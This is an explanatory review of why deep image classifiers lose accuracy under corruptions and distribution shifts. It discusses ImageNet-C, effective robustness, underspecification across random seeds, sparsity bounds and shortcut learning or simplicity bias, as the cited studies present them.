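# Why deep networks fail outside their training data: excess parameters, narrow training domains and weak regularisation

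## What it means for a network to fail outside its training data, and how the failure is measured

Deep neural networks are the standard tool for recognising what an image shows. A network is a long chain of simple arithmetic operations with thousands to billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, that determine which label it gives each image. A good network makes few mistakes on images that resemble its training examples. It may make many more when the same images contain blur, noise or fog, or when drawings replace the photographs, often where a person would have no trouble. Researchers call this a lack of robustness, or poor generalisation outside the training data, and have not settled what causes it.

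### What training achieves

Take a network that reads road signs from a car's camera. Its developers collect photographs, attach the right label to each ("stop", "give way", "60") and pick a loss function, which is a rule for scoring predictions. The loss is small when the network gives a high probability to the correct label and large when it does not. Training then adjusts the weights in many small steps so as to lower the average loss over the $n$ training photographs,

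$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\,y_i\big),$$

where $x_i$ is a photograph, $y_i$ its label, $f_\theta$ the network with weights $\theta$, and $\ell$ the loss. The procedure goes by the name of empirical risk minimisation.

A low average loss on old photographs is useful only if it carries over to the signs the car will pass next year. The assumption connecting the two is that a single probability distribution over images and labels, the training distribution, produces both the photographs in the training set and the ones still to come. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a monograph on the theory of deep learning, starts from this assumption and the classical question of how many examples it takes before the predictor with the lowest average loss on the sample comes close to the best one for the whole distribution. In practice, developers hold back some photographs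 and test on those. But Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) point out in *Accuracy on the Line* that a small test error certifies performance only on new samples from exactly the same distribution. It gives no guarantee for out-of-distribution (OOD) data, which the training distribution produces never or very rarely.

The size of modern networks adds to the difficulty. If the developers have 50,000 photographs and a network with ten million weights, the network is very likely over-parameterised, meaning that it has more parameters than it needs to fit the training set exactly. It can interpolate, which means fitting every training example, even a stop sign mislabelled "give way". Many different settings of the weights fit the photographs equally well but may classify a sign in fog differently. Regularisation is anything in training that favours some of these solutions over others. The textbook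 example is a penalty on large weights, and stopping the training early can have a similar effect.

### Corruptions, distribution shifts and adversarial examples

Suppose all the photographs come from Florida. The car could fail in a freak snowfall, after its owner ships it to Japan, or because a prankster has worked out exactly which specks of paint will make it read "stop" as "60". People use the word "robustness" for all three, but they are different problems.

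Drenkow, Sani and colleagues (2021), in *A Systematic Review of Robustness in Deep Learning for Computer Vision*, separate the snowfall from the move abroad by describing how an image comes about. The task fixes which things matter (here, the classes of sign). The environment adds weather, lighting and other objects that may stand in the way. A sensor with its own noise and lens records the scene, and a rendering step, such as JPEG compression, turns the recording into the final image. Each stage has its own probability distribution. A corruption, on this account, is an image for which the environment, the sensor or the rendering has taken an improbable value, so that $p(E = e) < \delta$ for some small $\delta$. Snow in Florida fits the description. It belongs to the same distribution as the sunny photographs, only far out in the tail. Japan does not fit, because there the signs, the script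 and the landscape all have different probabilities, and the distribution itself has changed. That is a true distribution shift. (Where the inputs change but the rule linking inputs to labels stays the same, statisticians speak of covariate shift; a foreign sign that looks familiar and means something else breaks the rule as well.)

Errors in snow barely change the average loss when snow is rare. If one photograph in a thousand shows it, a network that misreads every snowy sign loses a tenth of a percentage point of test accuracy, too little for anyone to notice. To reveal the weakness, a tester has to make the rare condition common. Drenkow and colleagues call this a "soft intervention", a term from causal inference. The tester replaces the usual distribution of weather with one that favours snow, keeps the mix of signs the same, and measures accuracy again.

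Whether a test set counts as a distribution shift depends on what one assumes about the world. Drenkow and colleagues acknowledge that if developers assume snow in Florida has a probability of exactly zero, the same snowy test set becomes a distribution shift. They also found that studies using artificial corruptions often do not examine how likely those corruptions are in practice. The distinction still matters for anyone looking for causes, because collecting more photographs in Florida would eventually turn up some snow but never a Japanese stop sign.

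The prankster is a different matter again. An adversarial example is an input altered on purpose, usually very slightly, to make a particular model err. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, put the contrast into two formulas. Robustness to corruptions is an average,

$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\big[P(f(c(x))=y)\big],$$

the probability of a correct label after a corruption $c$ picked without any regard to the network. Robustness to attack is a minimum,

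$$\min_{\|\delta\|_p<b} P(f(x+\delta)=y),$$

the accuracy that remains when an opponent adds the worst possible change $\delta$ within a size limit $b$. Neither quantity bounds the other in any useful way. Ordinary salt-and-pepper noise, which turns scattered pixels black or white, breaks the usual size limits on attacks without any effort, and a person looking at the noisy picture still reads the sign. Most of the evidence in the following sections concerns corruptions and distribution shifts, with attacks coming in where they bear on the same causes.

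### ImageNet-C and the mean corruption error

The usual test for corruptions is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich built from the validation images of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They wrote programs that apply 15 kinds of damage at five severities each, producing 75 altered versions of every image. Three kinds are noise (Gaussian, shot and impulse), four are blur (defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom), four imitate weather or daylight (snow, frost, fog and brightness), and four are digital (contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression). Under the benchmark's rules, researchers train on ordinary ImageNet, and on other data if they wish, but not on these corruptions, because testing a network on damage it was trained on reveals little about how it would perform on a new kind.

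Raw error rates are awkward to average, because fog hides an object more thoroughly than a change in brightness does. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore divide by the errors of AlexNet, an early and by now weak deep network. For a corruption $c$, with $E_{s,c}$ the error rate at severity $s$, the corruption error is

$$\mathrm{CE}_c=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}_{s,c}},$$

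and the mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of the 15 values, written as a percentage. AlexNet scores 100 by construction, and lower is better. The invented numbers below show how it works with only two corruptions.

| Error rate (%) | Clean | Sev. 1 | Sev. 2 | Sev. 3 | Sev. 4 | Sev. 5 | Sum, 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog, new network | 10 | 14 | 20 | 28 | 38 | 50 | 150 |
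| Fog, AlexNet | 40 | 46 | 52 | 60 | 68 | 74 | 300 |
| Brightness, new network | 10 | 12 | 15 | 18 | 22 | 25 | 92 |
| Brightness, AlexNet | 40 | 41 | 43 | 45 | 48 | 53 | 230 |

The corruption error is 150/300 = 50% for fog and 92/230 = 40% for brightness, so the mCE is 45. The new network makes fewer than half as many errors as AlexNet, but its clean error is also much lower. The relative mCE accounts for this by subtracting each network's clean error from its corruption error before dividing. This gives (150 − 50)/(300 − 200) = 100% for fog and (92 − 50)/(230 − 200) = 140% for brightness. The relative mCE is therefore 120, which means that corruption increases the new network's error more than AlexNet's on average.

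ResNet-50, a widely used network released several years after AlexNet, has a clean error of 23.9% against AlexNet's 43.5%. Its mCE is 76.7, but its relative mCE is 105.0. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that the architectures of those years had become more accurate in general but, apart from that, hardly more robust. An mCE quoted on its own can therefore be misleading as evidence about causes, because any change that makes a network better at everything will lower it.

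The benchmark also counts all 15 corruptions equally. Drenkow and colleagues object to this because frost on a lens and JPEG compression occur at very different rates and do different amounts of harm. The highest severity is also a doubtful test of a network. *SwordBench* (2026), which reuses the same corruptions, leaves out severity five because the damage often hides the object the network is supposed to name.

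### Effective robustness and the line

The plain mCE mixes ordinary accuracy with robustness, a problem that other measures share. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) give an example in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*. One model scores 80% on the standard test and 75% on a shifted one, while another scores 90% and 76%. The second is one point better on the shifted images, but its accuracy falls by 14 points between the tests, compared with five for the first. Separating robustness from ordinary accuracy requires knowing what shifted accuracy to expect from a given ordinary accuracy.

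Taori and colleagues collected 204 ImageNet models and tested them under 213 conditions. For the 78 models trained on standard ImageNet with no special effort at robustness, they plotted accuracy on the ordinary test set against accuracy on ImageNetV2. Other researchers had gathered this newer test set by repeating the original procedure as closely as they could. When Taori and colleagues rescaled the axes, the points lay close to a straight line, with $r^2$ = 1.00 to two decimals. Every model did worse on the new images, by an amount that could be predicted from its accuracy on the ordinary test set. People do about equally well on both sets.

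If $\beta(x)$ is the shifted accuracy that the line predicts for a model with ordinary accuracy $x$, the effective robustness of a model $f$ is

$$\rho(f)=\mathrm{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f)-\beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{ordinary}}(f)\big).$$

Suppose a road-sign network has 90% ordinary accuracy, and the line predicts 80% shifted accuracy for it. If it scores 83% on the shifted data, its effective robustness $\rho$ is three points. A remedy can raise $\rho$ while lowering both accuracies, so Taori and colleagues also report how much each remedy changes shifted accuracy. On shifts between datasets, few of the remedies they tested improved either measure much. The main exceptions were models trained on far more data, but even their gains were modest. The best of them cut the drop on ImageNetV2 from 8.6 points to 7.5.

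They also tested whether models that withstand artificial corruptions withstand natural shifts too. Among the models with a robustness remedy or extra training data, effective robustness on ImageNetV2 correlated only weakly with effective robustness to image corruptions ($r$ = 0.24) and not at all with robustness to adversarial attacks ($r$ = −0.05). Robustness to fog, for example, therefore can't be assumed to carry over to foreign signs. Robustness to some individual corruptions, such as brightness and Gaussian blur, tracked robustness to the dataset shifts more closely than the average over all corruptions did, but training on brightness or blur gave no substantial robustness to those shifts.

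Miller and colleagues extended the search for straight lines to more than 3,000 trained models, including older methods such as nearest neighbours and logistic regression, and to satellite images, wildlife cameras and several variants of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The fit was often close, with $R^2$ = 0.997 over 1,060 models for a reproduction of the CIFAR-10 test set and 0.990 for CIFAR-10 images with added fog. When they varied one thing at a time, changing a model's size, regularisation or optimiser, training it for longer, or training it on a random fraction of the data moved it along the line but not off it.

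If spare parameters or weak regularisation did special harm on unfamiliar images, one would expect the affected models to fall below the line, and on these shifts they did not. This evidence is limited to shifts where the models' accuracies follow a line, and on some shifts they don't. On tissue slides from a hospital absent from the training set, models with the same 95% ordinary accuracy scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance level, to 95%. The linear fit was also poor on CIFAR-10 images with added Gaussian noise ($R^2$ = 0.44).

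A simple model in the same paper explains both the line and its failure under noise. Let the label $y$ be $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and let the input be $y\mu$ plus Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ in each of $d$ directions. A linear classifier with weights $\theta$ then has accuracy

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\theta^\top\mu}{\sigma\|\theta\|}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Now shift the world: multiply the signal $\mu$ by $\alpha$ and the noise by $\gamma$, and push the signal some distance in a random direction. When $d$ is large, a random direction is almost at right angles to $\theta$, so the push has next to no effect on the classifier. What is left is the old argument of $\Phi$ multiplied by $\alpha/\gamma$. Apply $\Phi^{-1}$ to both accuracies, which is the rescaling Miller and colleagues use on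 their axes, and every linear classifier falls on one line with slope $\alpha/\gamma$, whatever its weights.

The derivation assumes that the noise varies across directions in the same proportions as the data. Real images vary a great deal in some directions and very little in others, so pixel noise that is equally strong in all directions changes those proportions. Classifiers that rely on the low-variance directions then lose the most accuracy, and two classifiers with equal accuracy on ordinary images can perform differently on noisy ones. Miller and colleagues tested this by adding noise with the same covariance as the CIFAR-10 images, and the fit of the line rose from 0.44 to 0.93. In the version of their model where the linear relation fails, ridge regularisation, a penalty on large weights, improved robustness. Regularisation may therefore help against noise, one of the most common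 corruptions in the literature, even though the same experiments suggest that it doesn't help with another kind of shift.

Ordinary and shifted accuracy can even be negatively correlated, so that models that do better on the usual test tend to do worse elsewhere. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that this can happen when noisy data is combined with nuisance features, which are parts of the input that don't help predict the label. The paper also proves a lower bound on the OOD error of linear classifiers under such conditions. Effective robustness is a sound measure only where someone has checked that the linear relationship between the two accuracies exists.

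### How large the gap was, and how large it is now

Drenkow and colleagues searched the literature from January 2012 to July 2021 and kept 53 studies. They describe accuracy losses between clean and naturally degraded images as often reaching 30 to 40%. Of 31 studies that tested several types of corruption, 20 found noise the most damaging. In eleven studies, networks still lost more than 20% of accuracy under noise even with the study's own remedy, and in six of those they lost more than 30%. The review uses "%" throughout, and it is not always clear whether this means percentage points. These results may slightly understate how much accuracy networks of the time lost on unfamiliar corruptions, since 18 of the 53 studies included corruptions in training, and in ten of those the test corruptions appeared to match the training ones.

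On ImageNet-C, later models have closed most of this gap. *DINOv3* (2025) presents a network with seven billion parameters that learned from images without labels, and tests it with a linear classifier on top. It scores 19.6 on ImageNet-C, where lower is better, against 24.1 for its predecessor DINOv2. PEcore and SigLIP 2, which learned from captioned images, score 22.7 and 30.0. The DINOv3 network's average error on the corrupted images is at most 19.6%, even if its score was divided by AlexNet's errors, because AlexNet's error rate cannot exceed 100%. The DINOv3 network's error on clean images is 11.6%, so the gap is at most eight points. These tests used images of 448 or 512 pixels a side, finer than was usual for the older networks, so the comparison with them is loose. Blur and compression may also no longer be rare for models trained on images from the web, which is why a newer benchmark,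 LAION-C, uses distortions meant to be unusual even there.

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, tested six models: four versions of OpenAI's CLIP, from 2021, and two of Meta's DINOv2, from 2023. These models turn an image into an embedding, a list of numbers that other programs then use. Liu and colleagues altered each image in nine ways at several strengths and measured how far the embeddings scattered, using the radius of the smallest ball that contains them all. Accuracy fell roughly linearly as the radius grew. The losses were moderate. CLIP's accuracy at naming ImageNet objects, without any training on ImageNet labels, fell from 68.4% to 59.0% under glass blur but by only 1.1 points when the contrast changed. The larger DINOv2, with a linear classifier trained on top, started at 86.6% and never lost more than 4.4 points.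 Frost did more damage on photographs of food, where CLIP lost 12.7 points and DINOv2 lost 9.1. Embeddings scattered more in the bigger CLIP models than in the smaller ones, but less in the bigger DINOv2 model than in the smaller one, which is some evidence against any simple rule about the number of parameters.

Vision-language models, which answer written questions about pictures, show a more uneven pattern. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested 11 open models from four families on 133 kinds and degrees of image alteration. On MMBench, a test that depends heavily on the picture, most mild corruptions lowered a model's score by a point or less. But mild glass blur lowered scores by about eight points on average, while drastic darkening lowered them by 1.6. Each model's worst alteration lowered its score by 26 to 34 points. Stretching and resampling caused the largest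 drops, and turning the picture upside down lowered scores more than 39 of the 42 corruptions did at full strength. Severity as people see it, which is how ImageNet-C grades its images, was a poor predictor of how much these models' scores fell.

Saxena and colleagues also ran every test with the picture removed, a control that other studies should adopt. Removing it lowered the models' scores by 44 to 51 points on MMBench, but by only 7 to 17 on MMMU-Pro, a set of university-level questions with images, because the models could often get the answer from the text. A small drop in score on MMMU-Pro when the images are blurred may therefore mean only that the model was not using the picture much.

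Strong noise still lowers accuracy in the most recent results. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) describes a version of the language model GLM-5.3 with an added component for processing images. On MMMU-Pro, mild noise ($\sigma$ = 0.10) made no measurable difference, but noise ten times as strong lowered accuracy over 1,730 questions from 62.7% to 41.3%. Erol (2026), in *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models*, tested two models, one with about 15 times as many parameters as the other, on 100 images that both had answered correctly. A light blur lowered each model's accuracy by three points. These are too few errors to show whether one model handles blur better than the other.

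The failure has shrunk a good deal on the standard corruptions but has not gone away. In the background section of their review, Drenkow and colleagues concede that the origins of the weakness "are not fully understood", but write in the same sentence that "over-parameterization, compact training domains, and under-regularized optimization are contributing factors". By a compact domain they presumably mean a narrow one, covering few kinds of image or few conditions. They cite no study for the claim and run no experiment on it, and the sentence leaves unclear whether each factor does harm alone or only in combination with the others. The road-sign network has ten million weights, photographs from a single state and no penalty on large weights, so it combines all three factors, and we could not tell from its failure in the snow which of them was responsible.

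## Why training data leave a network's behaviour elsewhere undetermined

Training a network selects one function from a very large set. The architecture, which includes the network's layout and number of weights, determines which functions are available. The training examples rule out functions that get them wrong, but many usually remain, and the optimiser, which adjusts the weights, ends at one of these. A narrow training domain rules out fewer functions, spare parameters make more available, and regularisation changes which one the optimiser reaches. All three factors can therefore change how a network treats unfamiliar images, though it does not follow that the change is for the worse.

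Training data can leave a model's behaviour elsewhere undetermined even when the model has only two weights. Zhao uses the equation $w_1+2w_2=1$, which describes a linear model with a single training example, the input (1, 2) with label 1. Infinitely many pairs of weights fit it. Gradient descent, the standard optimiser, moves the weights in small steps in whichever direction lowers the loss fastest. If it starts from zero, it ends at (1/5, 2/5), the solution with the smallest sum of squares, because every step is a multiple of the training input. If each weight is instead written as the square of another number, and gradient descent adjusts those numbers from very small starting values, the weights end close to (0, 1/2). Both solutions predict 1 for the training input and agree on every multiple of it, but on the input (2, −1) the first predicts 0 and the second −1/2.

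A second training example in another direction would determine both weights. Fixing $w_2$ at zero would also leave only one solution, $w_1=1$, but that solution is not necessarily right, since the label may depend on the second input. Zhao proves that as a penalty on squared weights gets weaker, the solution approaches (1/5, 2/5), the same weights that gradient descent finds with no penalty. Without explicit regularisation, the starting point and the way the weights enter the function still bias training towards certain solutions. Zhao warns that this bias does not guarantee good predictions.

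### A pixel that never varies

In *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026) imagine a network that learns to tell cats from dogs on photographs whose top-left pixel always happens to be red. Let $x$ be 0 for a cat and 1 for a dog, and let $y$ be 0 if that pixel is red and 1 if it is yellow. The developers want the rule $x$, but the rule $x \oplus y$ ("$x$ XOR $y$"), which equals 1 when exactly one of the two is 1, fits the training data just as well.

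| Photograph | Occurs in training | Answer of rule $x$ | Answer of rule $x \oplus y$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat, red corner | yes | cat | cat |
| Dog, red corner | yes | dog | dog |
| Cat, yellow corner | no | cat | dog |
| Dog, yellow corner | no | dog | cat |

More photographs with red corners won't separate the two rules, and neither will a held-out test set from the same source. A real network is still unlikely to start calling cats dogs because of one yellow pixel. The data don't rule this out, so the reason must be that the training procedure favours some rules over others.

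Aaronson and colleagues trace the puzzle to the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who in 1946 defined "grue" as green until some future date and blue afterwards. Every emerald anyone has seen is both green and grue. Goodman argued that "green" seems simpler only because we treat it as a basic word, and that it would seem contrived to people who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" instead. In a network, the way the weights represent functions corresponds to the choice of basic words, and one can imagine a representation in which $x \oplus y$ is the natural rule and $x$ the complicated one.

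### How much data a rare condition requires

Unlike the yellow pixel, fog usually appears in a small part of the training set. The classical theorem for a single distribution is a starting point for working out how much these examples help. It applies to a class of rules with VC dimension $V$, the size of the largest set of inputs that the rules can label in every possible combination. Apart from a logarithmic factor, a sample of order $V/\epsilon$ is enough that, with high probability, every rule in the class that fits the sample has an error of at most $\epsilon$ on new data from the same distribution.

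Aaronson and colleagues extend this to a changed distribution by means of the weight ratio, a quantity from earlier work on domain adaptation:

$$\rho(\epsilon)=\inf_{E:\;P_{\text{test}}(E)\ge\epsilon}\frac{P_{\text{train}}(E)}{P_{\text{test}}(E)}.$$

Here $E$ ranges over all events that have a probability of at least $\epsilon$ in deployment, and $\rho$ measures how much rarer such an event can have been in training. If $\delta$ is the accepted probability that the guarantee fails and $C$ is a constant, it is enough to have

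$$m\;\ge\;\frac{C\,V}{\epsilon\,\rho(\epsilon)}\,\log\frac{1}{\delta\,\epsilon\,\rho(\epsilon)}$$

training examples. The proof is short. A rule that errs on a fraction $\epsilon$ of the deployment data must err on at least $\epsilon\rho$ of the training distribution, so one can run the classical proof with $\epsilon\rho$ in place of $\epsilon$.

Suppose fog appears in 0.1% of the training photographs of road signs and in 20% of the pictures the car takes after its owner moves to the coast. The ratio for the event "fog" is 0.001/0.2 = 0.005, so $\rho$ is at most 0.005 for any error target up to 20%. The bound then requires about 200 times as much data as it would without the shift, and slightly more because of the logarithm. More data is needed because errors on foggy signs rarely show up in training. A rule that misreads a quarter of the foggy signs and nothing else is wrong on 5% of the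 pictures at the coast but on only 0.025% of the training distribution, or one photograph in 4,000.

The bound gives an amount of data that suffices in the worst case, and a real network may need far less. It also gives no useful figure for modern networks, whose VC dimension is typically far too large for theorems of this type to apply at realistic sample sizes. But it shows how two of the factors could combine. A richer class of functions raises $V$, a narrower training domain lowers $\rho$, and the amount of data required grows with $V/\rho$, so each amplifies the other's effect. If the event never occurs in training, as with the yellow pixel or the Japanese stop sign, then $\rho=0$ and the theorem gives no guarantee at any sample size.

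### Rules that use few features

Real systems do sometimes cope with things they have never met, so Aaronson and colleagues look for a guarantee that survives $\rho=0$. Their proposal is to restrict attention to sparse rules, which use at most $k$ of the $n$ features in the input. Let $d$ be the VC dimension of the rules once someone has fixed which $k$ features they may use. Leaving out logarithmic factors in $\epsilon$ and $\delta$, the theorem requires a sample of order

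$$\frac{d+k\log n}{\epsilon}.$$

The term $k\log n$ arises because the learner does not know in advance which features matter. It grows slowly, since going from a thousand features to a million only doubles $\log n$. With high probability, every sparse rule that fits the sample has an error of at most $\epsilon$ on any test distribution that agrees with the training distribution on the features the true rule uses and those the learned rule uses. All other features may change arbitrarily.

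A network can fail in deployment even when the features in the true rule have the same distribution as in training. Suppose the true rule is $x_1$, $x_2$ is 0 throughout training, and the network has learned $x_1 \oplus x_2$. If $x_2$ is 1 throughout deployment, every prediction is wrong, even though the distribution of $x_1$ hasn't changed. Checking that the signs have the same shapes and colours in the new place is therefore not enough. Developers also need to know which features their network uses, which is much harder to find out.

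Another version of the theorem also allows the relevant features to change, and computes the weight ratio on those features only. If fog changed none of the features that either rule uses, the factor of 200 would disappear.

The theorem applies to any sparse rule that fits the data, but it doesn't show that gradient descent will find one. In Zhao's example, ordinary gradient descent found (1/5, 2/5), which uses both inputs, although another solution uses only one. Sparsity also depends on what counts as a feature. If the features are pixels, a rule for recognising cats must use thousands of them, and "cat XOR corner pixel" uses just one more, so a preference for sparse rules would hardly distinguish the two. Aaronson and colleagues recognise that the choice of coordinates can be arbitrary, and they prove a second version of the theorem for rules that depend on a few directions in the input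 space, each of which may mix many pixels. For a broad family of such rules, the amount of data required grows in proportion to $n$ rather than $\log n$.

They also used census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. They trained logistic regression, a linear classifier, on people in California and tested it on people in Texas, with 711 input columns and a penalty that pushes weights to exactly zero. At one penalty strength, the model used about 102 columns and scored 87.5% on held-out Californians. With almost no penalty, it used about 702 and scored 87.6%, so an ordinary test would not have distinguished the two. In Texas, the 102-column model scored 86.8% and the 702-column model 77.3%. When the penalty was too strong and left only eight columns, the model did worse than the 102-column one in both states, scoring 82.5% in California and 81.7% in Texas.

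In this case, weak regularisation coincided with a large loss on shifted data and none on ordinary data. Aaronson and colleagues call this an association because they measured each column's shift separately and don't know which features the true rule uses. Some columns also exist only in the Californian data and contain only zeros for Texas, which may account for part of the loss. The result also comes from a linear classifier on census records, so it may not apply to a deep network on photographs.

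### Fifty networks from one recipe

A direct way to test whether the training data determine a deep network's behaviour is to train the same network many times, changing only the random seed. The seed sets the starting weights and the order of the training examples, and is unrelated to the task. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) did this with 50 copies of ResNet-50 in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many predictors with about the same held-out accuracy. This becomes a problem when those predictors behave differently outside the training domain.

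They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger network already trained on a much bigger image collection, varying only the seed and the initial values used in fine-tuning. The stress tests were ImageNet-C at its highest severity and ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in varied settings and positions. The table gives the average accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation across copies in brackets.

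| Test | ResNet-50, 50 copies | BiT, 30 copies |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelation | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| Brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

In both columns, the copies are almost equally accurate on ordinary images. On pixelated images, accuracies spread more than 20 times as widely among the ResNet-50 copies and eight or nine times as widely among the BiT copies. Within each group, a copy's accuracy on ordinary images was a poor predictor of its accuracy on a given corruption. Two copies of ResNet-50 gave different answers on 16% of ordinary test images and on 51% of ObjectNet images. Part of the greater disagreement on ObjectNet comes from lower accuracy, since two copies can be wrong in different ways. In a permutation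 test, which gives better evidence, the spread of the ResNet copies' accuracies on ObjectNet was larger than randomly scattered errors would produce (p = 0.002), while the spread on ordinary images was not (p = 0.2).

D'Amour and colleagues contrast underspecification with what they call structural failure, where using the wrong feature improves accuracy on the training data. For example, a network for diagnosing skin cancer relied on the ink surgeons had used to mark suspicious spots. The ink helped predict the diagnosis in training, so the most accurate predictor had to use it. Every copy of such a network should have the same defect, so a difference between copies points to underspecification instead.

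By that reasoning, the table also shows a failure shared by all 50 copies. Pixelation lowered the average ResNet-50's accuracy by about 56 points, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points between copies. D'Amour and colleagues describe changing the seed as a conservative probe because it explores only a small part of the set of equally good predictors, so the spread between copies is a lower limit on how much the data leave undetermined. The shared loss suggests that the training procedure settles what the data leave undetermined in much the same way each time.

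A problem is automatically underspecified when a network has more parameters than training examples. D'Amour and colleagues analysed a simple case mathematically, using a network with one hidden layer and random, fixed first-layer weights, and letting its size and the amount of data grow together. Two random draws of those weights gave the same error on ordinary data, but for any one draw, there was a small shift of the inputs that roughly tripled its error and barely affected the other draw. An attacker who knows the weights chooses this shift, so the result applies more directly to attacks than to natural changes such as fog.

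A narrow training domain can, however, cause underspecification even without over-parameterisation. D'Amour and colleagues also consider the standard model of an epidemic, which has two unknowns: the transmission rate $\beta$ and the number of days $D$ for which a person stays infectious. Early on, cases grow at the rate $\beta - 1/D$, so early data determine only that difference. An epidemic with $\beta=0.3$ and $D=10$ grows at 0.2 a day, as does one with $\beta=1.2$ and $D=1$. But about 30% of the population is infectious at the peak of the first epidemic, compared with about 1.5% in the second. More early observations would not settle the forecast, because they all come from one phase of the epidemic.

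### Shortcuts and the preference for simple rules

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a small experiment with pictures of stars and moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules fit these pictures: the shape of the object, its position, and the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. People use shape, but a fully connected network with three layers used position, and its accuracy fell to chance once the objects could appear anywhere.

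Geirhos and colleagues use the term shortcut for such a rule, which works on new data from the training distribution but fails on other data. One of their real-world examples is a network that seemed to detect pneumonia in X-ray scans but had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token in the scan, and combined this with the hospital's pneumonia rate. They say that the architecture, training data, loss function and optimiser decide which rule a network learns. For example, they say that a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters at every position, could not have learned the position shortcut. The usual loss function also does little to make a network keep learning once it has found one feature that separates the classes.

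This leaves open why a network learns one shortcut rather than another. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, tested the idea that it learns the simplest one. They used artificial data in which a feature is simpler if fewer cuts are needed to separate the classes. Each example consisted of 50 numbers, its features, and belonged to one of two classes. The first number was between 0.1 and 1 for the positive class and between −1 and −0.1 for the negative class, so a single cut at zero separated them. Each of the other 49 numbers fell into one of five intervals that alternated between the classes, so separating them took four cuts. Any one of the 50 numbers was enough to predict the class perfectly. Shah and colleagues then rotated the data at random, so that the features no longer lined up with the network's inputs.

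Shah and colleagues trained networks on examples with one simple feature and 49 complex ones. They then shuffled the simple feature among the test examples, which broke its link with the class and left everything else unchanged. Accuracy fell to chance. When they shuffled all 49 complex features instead, the networks still separated the classes perfectly. The same networks could learn the complex features, and reached 100% accuracy with them when the simple feature was removed from the data. In another test, a network with 2,000 hidden units relied on one simple feature and made no use of 249 complex ones. Penalties on large weights and dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not change the outcome. For a simplified version of the data, Shah and colleagues proved that gradient descent leads a network with one hidden layer to rely on the simple feature, even when the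 network is heavily over-parameterised.

In the terms of the sparsity theorem, these networks had learned a rule that used only one of the 50 features. The rule would still work however the other 49 changed, but it would fail completely if that one changed.

In another version, the simple feature predicted the class only 95% of the time, while the complex ones, now with seven intervals, were always right. The networks still relied on the simple feature, even though the complex ones offered a more accurate rule, and scored about 95% on the test set. They fitted between 98% and 99.9% of the training examples, presumably by memorising most of the exceptions to the simple rule.

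Shah and colleagues repeated the test with images, each made of a handwritten digit above a small photograph. A zero always came with a car and a one with a truck. Four standard architectures used the digit and ignored the photograph, although one of them reached 95.4% accuracy when it had only the photographs to learn from. The dataset is still artificial, and they present the extension to ordinary photographs as a conjecture, whose key assumption is that spurious features tend to be simple. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, point out that earlier demonstrations relied on semi-synthetic data because features are easier to define there. They give a rigorous definition, but only for networks with a single hidden layer. Texture is a popular candidate for the simple feature in real photographs, but nobody has listed all the features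 in such images and measured their complexity.

### When the simple rule is the right one

A preference for simple rules probably also explains why networks don't learn a rule that depends on the yellow pixel, since "cat" is simpler than "cat XOR pixel colour" in most ways of writing rules down. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) cites earlier work in which building a stronger preference for simple functions into a network improved its performance on image tasks, and argues that the effect should be studied separately for different kinds of task. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) raises a more basic difficulty, which is that showing that training favours simple functions does not explain why those functions should generalise. Explaining that requires a further assumption about the problem, and the stars and moons example shows that this assumption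 can fail.

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, offer an account of when simplicity helps. They treat learning as compression. To transmit the labels of $N$ examples, one first describes a rule $p$, which costs $L(p)$ bits, and then corrects its mistakes, which costs a certain number of bits per example. The learner chooses the rule with the smallest value of

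$$L(p)+N\cdot(\text{excess bits per example}).$$

In an invented example, a shortcut takes 100 bits to describe plus an extra half bit per training example, while the right rule takes 1,100 bits and nothing extra. The shortcut gives the shorter total description with fewer than 2,000 examples, and the right rule does with more. Networks trained to tell whether coloured handwritten digits were below five behaved this way. Colour matched the answer in 75% of the images, and shape matched it in all of them. Networks trained on small sets of images relied on colour, while those trained on larger sets relied on shape.

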